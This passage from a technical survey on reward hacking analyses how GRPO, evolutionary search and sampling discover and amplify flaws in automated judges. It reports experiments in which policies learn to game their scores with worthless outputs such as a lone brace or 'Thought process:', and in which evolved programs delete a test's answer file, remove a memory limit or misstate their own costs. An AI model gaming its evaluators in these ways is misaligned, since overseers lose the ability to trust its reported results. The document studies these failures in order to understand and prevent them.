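averaged over prompts, where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. Answers with positive advantages become likelier, and the others become less likely. This is the policy gradient with advantages in place of raw scores. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyze GRPO in this simple form, which omits two common refinements that limit how far the policy moves.

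With a pass-or-fail judge, the advantage depends only on how many answers in the group pass. For a group of eight:

| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

In a group of eight attempts, a lone pass gets seven times the advantage of a pass that shares its group with six other passes. A group of eight accepted exploits does not change the policy, because an exploit has an effect only when another attempt in its group scores differently.

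Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread also removes the scale of the scores. A judge that awards 100 for a pass produces the same advantages as one that awards 1. If a five-point judge gives a group only 2s and 3s, the advantages are the same as if the 2s were fails and the 3s were passes. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter only when a group contains at least three different scores.

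### Why a score with a jump still gives a slope

GRPO can learn from a verdict that jumps from 0 to 1 because it changes the probabilities of answers and leaves the answers themselves alone. For one prompt, the policy's average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$$

Each reward $r(y)$ is fixed at 0 or 1, and each probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ is a smooth function of the parameters because a neural network computes it from smooth operations. The average reward is the sum of these probabilities weighted by the fixed rewards, so it is also smooth, and it has a slope wherever the policy gives some probability to both passing and failing answers.

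Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward doesn't change this slope. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

GRPO uses the group's mean score as $b$. Because this mean includes the answer's own score, it multiplies the expected step by $(n-1)/n$ without changing its direction. GRPO then divides by the spread of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt counts.

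A toy example shows how large the slope is. Suppose the policy writes a certain exploit with probability $p$, the judge accepts the exploit at rate $a$, and the judge rejects everything else. Let a single parameter control $p$ through its logit, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The average reward is $ap$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = a\,p(1-p)$$

This slope is positive for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, however abrupt the verdict, but it approaches zero as $p$ does. If the judge accepts the exploit 63% of the time, the slope is 0.16 when half the answers use the exploit, 0.006 when 1% do, and less than one millionth when one in a million does.

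If $z$ moves at a speed equal to the slope, then $p$ grows at a rate of $a\,p^2(1-p)^2$. From a small starting value $p_0$, $p$ takes about $1/(a p_0)$ units of time to reach one half. Halving the acceptance rate $a$ doubles this wait, and halving the starting probability $p_0$ roughly doubles it. The wait therefore depends on the product $a p_0$, which is the exploit's exposure apart from a factor for batch size.

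In practice the judge also passes some ordinary answers. If they pass at rate $q$, the slope becomes $(a-q)\,p(1-p)$. The policy moves towards the exploit only if the judge passes the exploit more often than ordinary answers.

### What repetition adds

In the best-of-n example with a pass-or-fail judge, correct answers limited the exploit to 3% of the answers returned on the easier problem. Repeated selection removes that limit because a policy controls whether it attempts a problem but not directly whether the attempt is correct, and most attempts at a hard problem fail.

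In a simplified form of training, a program keeps the answers that pass and retrains the policy to produce real attempts and exploits in the same proportions as the kept answers. Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by $a/q$, where $a$ is the exploit's pass rate and $q$ is the pass rate of real attempts. If the judge accepts a lone brace 63% of the time and real attempts pass 20% of the time, the odds roughly triple each round. An exploit that starts at 1% of answers then reaches about half of them after four rounds. If real attempts pass 76% of the time, the odds shrink each round. The example ignores that real attempts improve during training.

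Li and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO when the reward is the sum of two pass-or-fail rewards, one for correctness and one for something easier, such as brevity. In their model, a policy chooses among three behaviours. The first earns nothing, the second always earns the easy reward, and the third is an attempt at correctness that sometimes fails. Training converges on the second behaviour whenever all three start with nonzero probability. In their example, 45% of answers are initially attempts at correctness and 5% are the easy behaviour. The share of attempts at correctness grows for a while and then falls.

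In one experiment, a small language model received one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder of a large power divided by 21, it gave a wrong answer in eight tokens, which still earned the point for length. The total score could be 0, 1 or 2, and neither reward was faulty by itself.

The theorem describes the average update and leaves out chance. It implies that a behaviour with a starting probability of one in a billion eventually takes over, but it puts no limit on how long this takes, which may be far longer than any real training run. Only experiments can show whether selection finds a flaw within a realistic budget.

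### Fourteen planted patterns and seven judges

In the most direct experiment, Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which exploit a policy would learn first, and recorded the predictions before training began. They tested 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier researchers had collected by probing judges. Besides the lone brace and "Thought process:", these included gibberish, the single word "True", a fake system notice, and "C'est correct".

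Each of the seven judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts. Six also marked ordinary answers from the policy, half of which were right and half wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Worthless answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 98% | Brace 63%, "Thought process:" 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93% | "Thought process:" 37%, brace 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 97% | Bare claim that theorems prove the answer 90%, claim to have used advanced algorithms 61%, fake system notice 30% |
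| xVerify-0.5B-I | 99% | None above 0.4% |
| General-Verifier | 99% | At least one pattern, about 10% of the time or more |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | "Thought process:" 86%, brace 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Not measured | Brace 85%, "Thought process:" 3% |

Neither high accuracy on ordinary answers nor larger size protected judges against the patterns. The largest judge accepted the brace most often, while the smallest accepted almost nothing. The flaws also differed between judges. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected every other pattern. Lyu and colleagues left this judge out of training because they expected too few rewarded exploits.

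The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. To plant the patterns, Lyu and colleagues took 2,000 of the policy's own correct solutions, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. About a quarter of each version's examples were worthless.

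They then sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure its propensity to write each pattern, $\hat p$. Every training step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, or 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step was

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \hat p \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

For example, a pattern in 2% of answers that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 2.56.

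The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 trained the three versions of the policy with each of four core judges, on both hard and easy problems. Another nine trained the three versions on hard problems with each of three further judges, held back to test whether the predictions applied to other judges. The remaining three were controls without planting. A hidden program checked whether answers were correct. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

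### Which pattern the policy exploited first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and how often the policy wrote it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the one written most often in only two. In five runs, it was highest on neither measure.

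False-positive rate alone still helped predict whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and higher exposure 97.4% of the time. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, at 37.9% on the same measure.

The 12 successes are not fully independent, because they come from only three versions of the policy. Six further runs address this because each had its own starting policy. In each run, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which the policy wrote one pattern more often but the judge accepted the other more often. They ran each pair twice, and the table shows the first run for each pair.

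| Judge | Planted patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Advanced algorithms / theorems | 2.1% / 0.6% | 61% / 90% | 3.3 / 1.4 | Advanced algorithms, step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Brace / "Thought process:" | 2.5% / 0.7% | 69% / 86% | 4.3 / 1.5 | Brace, step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Theorems / system notice | 1.4% / 1.9% | 90% / 30% | 3.2 / 1.4 | Theorems, step 60 |

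The pattern with higher exposure came first in all six runs. The judge's false-positive rates predicted the wrong pattern in the first two pairs, and propensity did so in the third. Across the main runs and these six, with each starting policy counted once, exposure predicted the correct pattern for all nine policies, propensity for four, and false-positive rate for two.

Exposure was also related to timing, with the onset step close to inversely proportional to exposure, as in the toy example. In the main runs, the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 answers with a given pattern by the time that pattern met the definition of exploitation. In the six extra runs, onset came at 62% to 73% of the step predicted by the fitted line, which was early but within the stated margin of error.

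Exposure predicts only which exploit spreads first. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern had the lower false-positive rate, the less common pattern overtook it before the end. Early on, an exploit competes mainly with honest attempts, which usually fail. Once exploits fill most of the group, the mean score rises to the first exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still gain. A flaw with low exposure at the start can therefore matter most by the end, provided the policy keeps producing it.

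Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of the four runs, while false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth, exposure predicted the fake system notice, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time and was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers, so the policy had little to gain from it. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold first, but the policy already produced several others, and exploitation of another pattern began just 10 and 20 steps later than before.

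### Why it happened only on hard problems

In the 12 runs on easy problems, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern, even those with exposures as high as 9.4. In the main runs on hard problems, it exploited patterns with exposures as low as 1.92. The policy had originally succeeded in about 17% of attempts on the hard problems and 76% on the easy ones.

The advantage formula accounts for much of this. During the first ten steps, the three vulnerable core judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. For a group in which a share $q$ passes, an accepted answer has advantage

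$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An accepted exploit thus gained 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the worthless patterns on both sets, so they were no stricter on easy problems.

Rejected exploits also count against a pattern. If the judge accepts a brace 63% of the time and other answers 65% of the time, the brace's average advantage is slightly negative. Subtracting the judge's overall acceptance rate from the pattern's false-positive rate therefore gave a score that predicted exploitation a little better than exposure did, mainly because it gave lower scores to the patterns on easy problems that exposure had overrated. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the spread, which would reduce the advantages on both sets but leave them at a ratio of about two to one.

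The two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty. The gap in acceptance rates persisted among problems from a single source, which makes difficulty the likelier cause. But Lyu and colleagues did not train on such a matched set.

### What happened without planting

In the three control runs, the policy was fine-tuned in the same way, but without any worthless examples. It then trained on hard problems against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable of the core judges, and exploited none of the 14 patterns in 300 steps. Exploitation appeared in all three matching runs with planted patterns. In a separate check, the policy without planted patterns trained against R1-Distill-Verifier. Five of the 76,800 answers it wrote during training matched a pattern, and no exploitation followed.

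These are failures of selection against judges with glaring flaws. The cause was propensity. Before training, Lyu and colleagues had sampled the original policy eight times on each of 21,845 problems, and just 19 of the 174,760 answers matched any pattern. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the combined exposure would have been

$$256 \times \frac{19}{174{,}760} \approx 0.03$$

rewarded exploits per step. That is about 70 times below the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold first. At a constant rate, collecting 300 rewarded exploits, towards the low end of the observed range, would take about 10,800 steps. The runs lasted 300.

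The true wait could be shorter, because each reward makes the exploit slightly more common and the rate would not stay constant. In the planted runs, the patterns that took hold first earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial exposure on average. The wait could also be longer, because the 0.03 combines 14 patterns and assumes a judge that never rejects any of them, and because planted patterns tended to fade unless the judge rewarded them. Enlarging the batch would not shorten the wait in proportion. Twice as many answers contain about twice as many exploits, but training averages over the batch, so each exploit carries half the weight.

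For this policy, then, people rather than selection discovered the flaws. They planted the flaws and showed that selection would amplify them. That supports the weak claim only for exploits the policy already writes often enough. The control runs also don't show that pass-or-fail scoring provided the protection, because no run compared it with graded scores from the same judges.

In the core runs, exploitation became more common as the planted dose rose, though the trend falls just short of statistical significance. None of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at a dose of 0.3% led to exploitation, compared with two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. Lyu and colleagues also cite earlier work on a number puzzle, in which cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning even when cheating examples made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data. A real data set could contain that much by accident,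 especially if another model wrote it.

The controls also don't show that unplanted policies are generally safe. Lyu and colleagues used R1-Distill-Verifier as their known vulnerable judge because a policy had exploited it in other researchers' earlier reinforcement learning runs. The result from Lyu and colleagues covers one small policy, 300 steps, and 14 patterns that their detectors could recognize.

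### Exploits that needed no planting

Other policies have found exploits unaided, mostly under scores with more than two values. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the judge that rewarded stray brackets and HTML tags was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer and marked each response from 1 to 5. Under this judge, a policy of the same size fell from 37.5% to 1.9% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. When a simple rule checked the answers instead, the same policy reached 72.9%.

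Nobody had taught this policy to write extra brackets. Mathematical solutions already contain some, so a policy could perhaps find the exploit gradually, if adding a few more raised the mark a little. Replacing a whole solution with a single brace is a much bigger change. The experiment doesn't settle whether the five-point scale helped, because it didn't test the same judge with pass-or-fail verdicts.

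A second case comes from rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A language-model judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share it met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

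Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Each verdict is binary, but the total gives partial credit and can take many values.

Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger language models as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge's scores climbed steeply while the panel's levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

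GPT-OSS-120B was a much better judge. Before training, its false-positive rate on individual criteria was about 5%, while GPT-4o-mini's was 10% on medical questions and 20% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected was 15% to 28% and did not grow. The panel also consists of language models, but it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

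The policy exploited mundane errors in the judge's grading. The judge credited answers that gave only one of two required facts, that only implied a required claim, or that were merely on the right topic. A policy often writes such answers from the start, without having the behavior planted. This helps explain why selection readily found these flaws but not the lone brace. The mix of exploits barely changed during training, but the policy produced more of them.

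### When exploitation begins

Even an exploit that the policy can write may take hold early, late or never within a run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this timing in a test environment called CHERRL, which plants the flaw in the judge and does not change the policy's earlier training. One language model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as a particular word or self-praise. The score was therefore graded, but the reward for the exploit was all or nothing.

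The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never did so for blessing phrases on an instruction-following task or for a special format on medical questions, possibly because those features were too rare in answers of that kind. It did exploit each feature on the other task, with blessing phrases taking until only step 68.

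Features tended to take hold earlier when they accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two tasks and took hold after step 450 on both. The features with ratios above 1 took hold by about step 116. When a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with them, before the bonus has had much effect. The pattern is based on six cases, but it held when they changed the size of the bonus.

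After onset, the outcome depended more on whether the policy could produce the feature reliably. When asked directly, the policy produced the required format only 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Exploitation of the format spread much more slowly than exploitation of the other features. It took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

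Programming tasks give similar results. Lyu and colleagues cite CATCH, another test environment, in which researchers built loopholes into coding problems. The model's initial tendency to cheat affected when cheating emerged, as did the difficulty of earning the reward honestly.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest set of timings, from 325 GRPO runs on coding problems. The score was close to pass or fail. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that served as the loophole. In one version, the policy could write its own test function, which the weaker check would run. In the other, it could memorize the example tests in the prompt. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated.

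Policies that cheated more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. This does not contradict the findings on exposure, because those ranked different exploits within the same run, with the same problems and training settings. Deng and colleagues compared different policies and settings, which can change both how strongly honest solutions compete with cheating and how fast the policy learns. Onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings, so they predicted a range of onset times instead of a single step. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the median onset for eight new training setups of a larger model with an average error of 11%.

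Training on easy problems first made cheating start earlier than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come later, when correct answers are too rare to compete with an exploit the policy has already found. This fits the result on hard math problems. They also designed orders to delay cheating and chose them with the simulator's help. These orders delayed the onset of cheating by 97% on average compared with four standard ones.

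Cheating also started earlier with larger groups. Deng and colleagues tried between 16 and 64 answers per prompt and note that a rare exploit is more likely to appear when there are more answers. The advantage formula gives a second reason. If one answer in a group of $n$ passes and the rest fail, its advantage is $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 3.75 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. On a problem that the policy cannot yet solve, quadrupling the group therefore roughly doubles the average push towards a rare exploit, even after the program averages over the larger group.

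## Evolutionary search, and a comparison of methods on an equal budget

GRPO stores what selection finds in the policy's parameters. Evolutionary search stores it in the answers themselves. It keeps a population of candidate answers and repeats four steps:

1. Variation: a program makes new candidates by altering old ones or combining parts of two.
2. Scoring: the judge scores each new candidate.
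3. Selection: the program keeps the highest-scored candidates and discards the rest.
4. Inheritance: the survivors become the parents of the next round, so a new candidate starts with most of what its parent already had.

Best-of-n sampling draws each answer independently, so a near miss has no influence on the next answer. Evolutionary search keeps a small improvement and builds on it, but only if the judge scores it higher.

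### An exploit with five parts

Suppose a judge gives full marks to any essay, however poor, that has a confident opening, a made-up citation, numbered headings, a particular stock phrase and a closing claim to have checked every fact. Each feature appears in a tenth of attempts, independently of the others.

If the judge gives credit only to essays with all five features, a random essay succeeds with probability $0.1^5$, and the search takes 100,000 tries on average. Inheritance does not help, because an essay with four of the features scores the same as an essay with none, so selection does not favor it.

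Now suppose the judge gives one point for each feature. The search tries one missing feature at a time and keeps it once it appears. Each feature takes ten tries on average, so all five take 50. The table lists some variations.

| What earns credit | How the search proceeds | Average tries to get all five |
|---|---|---|
| Only all five together | Any method | 100,000 |
| One point per feature | Independent samples, nothing inherited | 100,000 |
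| One point for any three, a second for all five | Keeps gains, retries all missing features at once | About 210 |
| One point per feature | Keeps gains, retries one missing feature at a time | 50 |
| One point per feature | Keeps gains, retries all missing features at once | About 22 |

With a budget of 50 tries, the best of 50 independent essays usually has only two of the features.

How easily a judge can be exploited here depends on whether it gives an intermediate score for partial success, which even a very coarse scale allows. A judge with three possible scores is almost as easy to exploit as one with six, while a judge with a hundred possible scores would still take 100,000 tries if it gave no credit for parts.

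Rounding this judge's scores to pass or fail, with a pass only for all five features, would multiply the number of tries needed to find the exploit by 2,000. This counts against the strong claim that coarser scores don't help, but the protection applies only to exploits that need several parts. A single-part exploit, such as a lone brace, takes ten tries to find at a rate of one in ten, whether or not the judge gives partial credit.

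The example also favors evolution by assuming that each feature raises the score on its own and that no later change removes it. If the made-up citation lowered the score until the other four features were in place, partial credit would steer the search away from the exploit.

### Averaging over random changes

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that get a slope from a score with no slope of its own. They work on a list of numbers $\theta$, which could be the settings of a machine or the parameters of a policy. The program makes many copies of $\theta$, adds random noise to each, scores the copies, and moves $\theta$ towards the ones that scored well. The method climbs the average score over the noise:

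$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

Here $f$ is the score, $\varepsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. The average is smooth for the same reason a policy's average reward is, but the randomness comes from altering parameters instead of sampling answers. The score can be just 0 or 1, as with the policy gradient. Many implementations replace the scores with ranks before averaging.

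If a score is 0 below some threshold $c$ and 1 above it, its average over the noise is $\Phi\big((\theta-c)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth S-shaped curve. When $\theta$ lies one $\sigma$ below the threshold, 16% of the copies pass, and the search can use them to estimate which way to move. At three $\sigma$ below, about one copy in 740 passes, and at five, one in 3.5 million. The slope is still nonzero there, but a program with a few thousand copies would get only zeros and estimate the slope as zero. Averaging therefore smooths a step only near enough to the threshold for the random changes to cross it. A larger $\sigma$ extends that distance but also disturbs everything about $\theta$ that already worked.

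### What random mutation has found

Evolutionary search exploited flawed scores long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' accounts of evolved solutions that surprised them.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving fast over the ground. He expected them to evolve ways to walk, but some became tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Evolution is well suited to finding this exploit because each small increase in height makes a creature fall slightly faster and score slightly higher.

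Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft, using a score that penalized excessive force. Some controllers earned near-perfect scores by applying forces so large that the number overflowed in the simulator, which then recorded a force of zero. Those forces would have wrecked a real aircraft. Partial credit probably did not lead the search to this flaw, since forces somewhat larger than normal but too small to overflow would have scored worse, but a mutation could skip that range.

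In the third case, the score is nearly pass-or-fail. GenProg, which repairs software by evolving changes to it, worked on a faulty sorting program whose tests checked whether the output list was in order. One evolved repair made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another case, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and the evolved repair deleted that file.

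These cases are good evidence for the weak claim, because nobody used the scorer's gradient and most digital evolution varies its candidates at random, without any understanding of what the scorer measures. It is hard to estimate from them how much search it takes to find a flaw, because the collection consists of memorable successes. We can't tell from it how many runs missed a flaw, or how the same runs would have gone under a coarser score.

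### Language models as the source of variation

In recent evolutionary search, a language model replaces random mutation. The search program puts an earlier candidate into a prompt, often with its score and a few other candidates, and asks the model for a better version. The candidates are usually computer code, because the search program can run code and measure the result.

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three such systems to ten problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs and routing data. Each run lasted 100 rounds. On most of the problems, the best evolved programs matched or beat the best published ones, typically for less than $30 per run.

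Cheng and colleagues recommend using smooth scores and giving broken programs a low score rather than zero because, as in the five-part example, a program that fails outright may contain most of a good idea. In one run, a candidate timed out after 600 seconds. After the language model repaired it, it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. They did not compare smooth and coarse versions of the same score on the same problem, so their advice is based on cases like this and on experience.

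They also report many exploits. One task was to spread the work of a large model, which has parts called experts, evenly over the processors that serve it. The language model balanced the work very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In another task, a program had to send data to several places cheaply, and it cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

Exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of editing a marked section. In a task about placing models on processors, it deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and carried on without any limit. If the language model had been allowed to edit only the marked section, it could not have touched that variable. Cheng and colleagues give no counts, but the finding is plausible and has little to do with smoothness,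 because restricting edits makes some exploits impossible to write. These exploits also seem to take a single step, so the search would need no partial credit to find them.

A pass-or-fail judge can still provide something like partial credit for evolutionary search if it judges many answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves whole agents, meaning language models together with the code that directs their work.

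Each evaluation tries one agent on one task and adds a success or a failure to the agent's record. The search then ranks each agent by a cautious estimate of its success rate, the 5th percentile of the success rates consistent with its record. An agent with 80 successes in 100 tries scores about 0.73, and one with 8 in 10 scores about 0.53. Making each verdict coarser does not make selection among agents equally coarse, because the ranking combines many verdicts. An agent whose habits fool the judge on a few more tasks than its parent's did still ranks higher.

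Some of these verdicts came from language models that reviewed scientific papers written by the evolving agents. One reviewer, which had itself evolved under a fixed criterion, accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. No human read the AI-written papers, so it is unknown how much of the excess was error. Reviewers did disagree with each other, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another only 5%. In response, Iacob and colleagues replaced the reviewer during the search and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates, 29% to 31% for AI-written papers and 32% for human papers from a public data set. But an incentive to reject AI-written papers would lower their acceptance rate whatever their quality.

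### Evolution against independent sampling

Whether inheritance is worthwhile depends on how the search budget is measured. Researchers usually compare evolution with independent sampling at an equal number of candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this favours evolution. The prompt for an evolved candidate contains the program under revision and some of its predecessors, so each candidate uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. At equal numbers of candidates, evolution therefore uses about six times as many tokens.

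They analyzed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with GPT-5-mini writing the programs, and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best sampled score at an equal token budget, after they removed exploits. The last two columns describe the faulty programs the scorers accepted and show how many re-examined evolutionary runs had such a program as their best.

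| Task | Evolution ÷ sampling | Faulty program the scorer accepted | Runs it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem: place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle | 1.23 to 1.28 | None | 0 of 120 |
| Packing circles into a square | 1.01 to 1.04 | None | 0 of 120 |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.02 to 1.04 | Schedules 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | 0.99 to 1.05 | Sends nothing, or misstates its own costs | 2 of 113 for each |
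| Placing language models on processors | 1.00 | Answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |

Evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and was slightly behind on one. Its lead was larger only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of small improvements, which is also the condition under which inheritance helps in the five-part example.

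The result may not hold on a larger budget, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, whereas sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks. How much evolution adds depends on the language model as well as the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 53% to 59% on the task of sending data between clouds, where it had gained almost nothing with GPT-5-mini.

The transaction task shows how inheritance can spread an exploit. Before the audit, one evolutionary method scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling because of a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. After the audit, the ratio was 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scored programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

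The evidence that inheritance multiplies an exploit after its discovery is much stronger than the evidence that it helps to discover one. Sampling would have scored about as high as evolution if it had found this exploit, but its failure to find it could be chance. The exploit won three of the 120 evolutionary runs, which had 200 candidates each, so it was discovered about once per 8,000 candidates. If independent samples contained the exploit at the same rate, a pool of 8,000 would miss it 37% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs scheduled every transaction, although the scorer had the same flaw.

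### Four searches through 72 rule systems

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compares best-of-n, evolution and reinforcement learning. Its test environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. In each, the policy receives a regulation, a role to play, and a list of what gains or loses points, then writes a plan in prose. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies the actions in the plan, works out their effects, and adds up the points. The policy is not given the simulator's list of actions or the rules that determine their effects.

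In one system, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an air fare and 50 points for arriving. Reinforcement learning produced a plan based on hidden-city ticketing, buying a cheaper ticket to a city further on and leaving at the stopover. The plan included taking only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer numbers off such bookings.

The rule systems come in three sets. The historical set has 32 systems based on real regulations, without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. The synthetic set has 20 systems with planted loopholes, and the fictional set moves those 20 to invented worlds. The measure is recall, the share of withheld amendments that would have closed a loophole used by at least one discovered plan. A language model decided what counted as a match and agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

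Each method could write 60 plans per rule system, using the same policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

- Best-of-n wrote all 60 plans without any feedback. Every distinct strategy counted towards recall, not only the highest-scored plan.
- Iterated prompting worked in rounds. After each round, a language model wrote new rules to block the loopholes found so far and added them to the prompt.
- Evolution picked two high-scoring plans, had a language model combine and alter them, and kept the highest-scored plans.
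- Reinforcement learning ran for ten steps of six plans each, with the same growing list of rules, and updated the policy after every step.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolution | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning led on the historical rules by 7.5 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per historical system, in which case the lead would be 24 amendments out of 320. Reinforcement learning also had the highest precision, with 91% of its strategies matching a real amendment, compared with 84% for best-of-n.

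Reinforcement learning led on real regulations but not on the planted loopholes. Evolution was marginally ahead on the synthetic set, and best-of-n came first on the fictional set, 8.5 points above reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted system concentrates its weaknesses in one place, so recall levels off early and the methods score closer together. That explains a smaller lead, but not why reinforcement learning scored 8.5 points below a method that gets no feedback. The comparison therefore does not support a general ranking of the methods.

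The methods also used different amounts of compute. Producing sixty plans takes more compute when each prompt carries a growing list of rules, when a language model has to combine two earlier plans, or when training follows every step. Best-of-n used the least of the four, and would probably look better if all four used the same number of tokens.

Mentioning many tricks also inflates a plan's recall. The first strategy that reinforcement learning found in each historical system already covered 44% of the amendments on average, compared with 34% for the first best-of-n strategy. The reinforcement learning plan for air fares matched nine out of ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their matching method may give too much credit to broad strategies.

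### Ranks were enough

The reward for reinforcement learning in SocioHack used the order of the points but not their size. A plan that broke a rule, or that the simulator could not read, earned nothing. Any other plan earned

$$R = \eta + q$$

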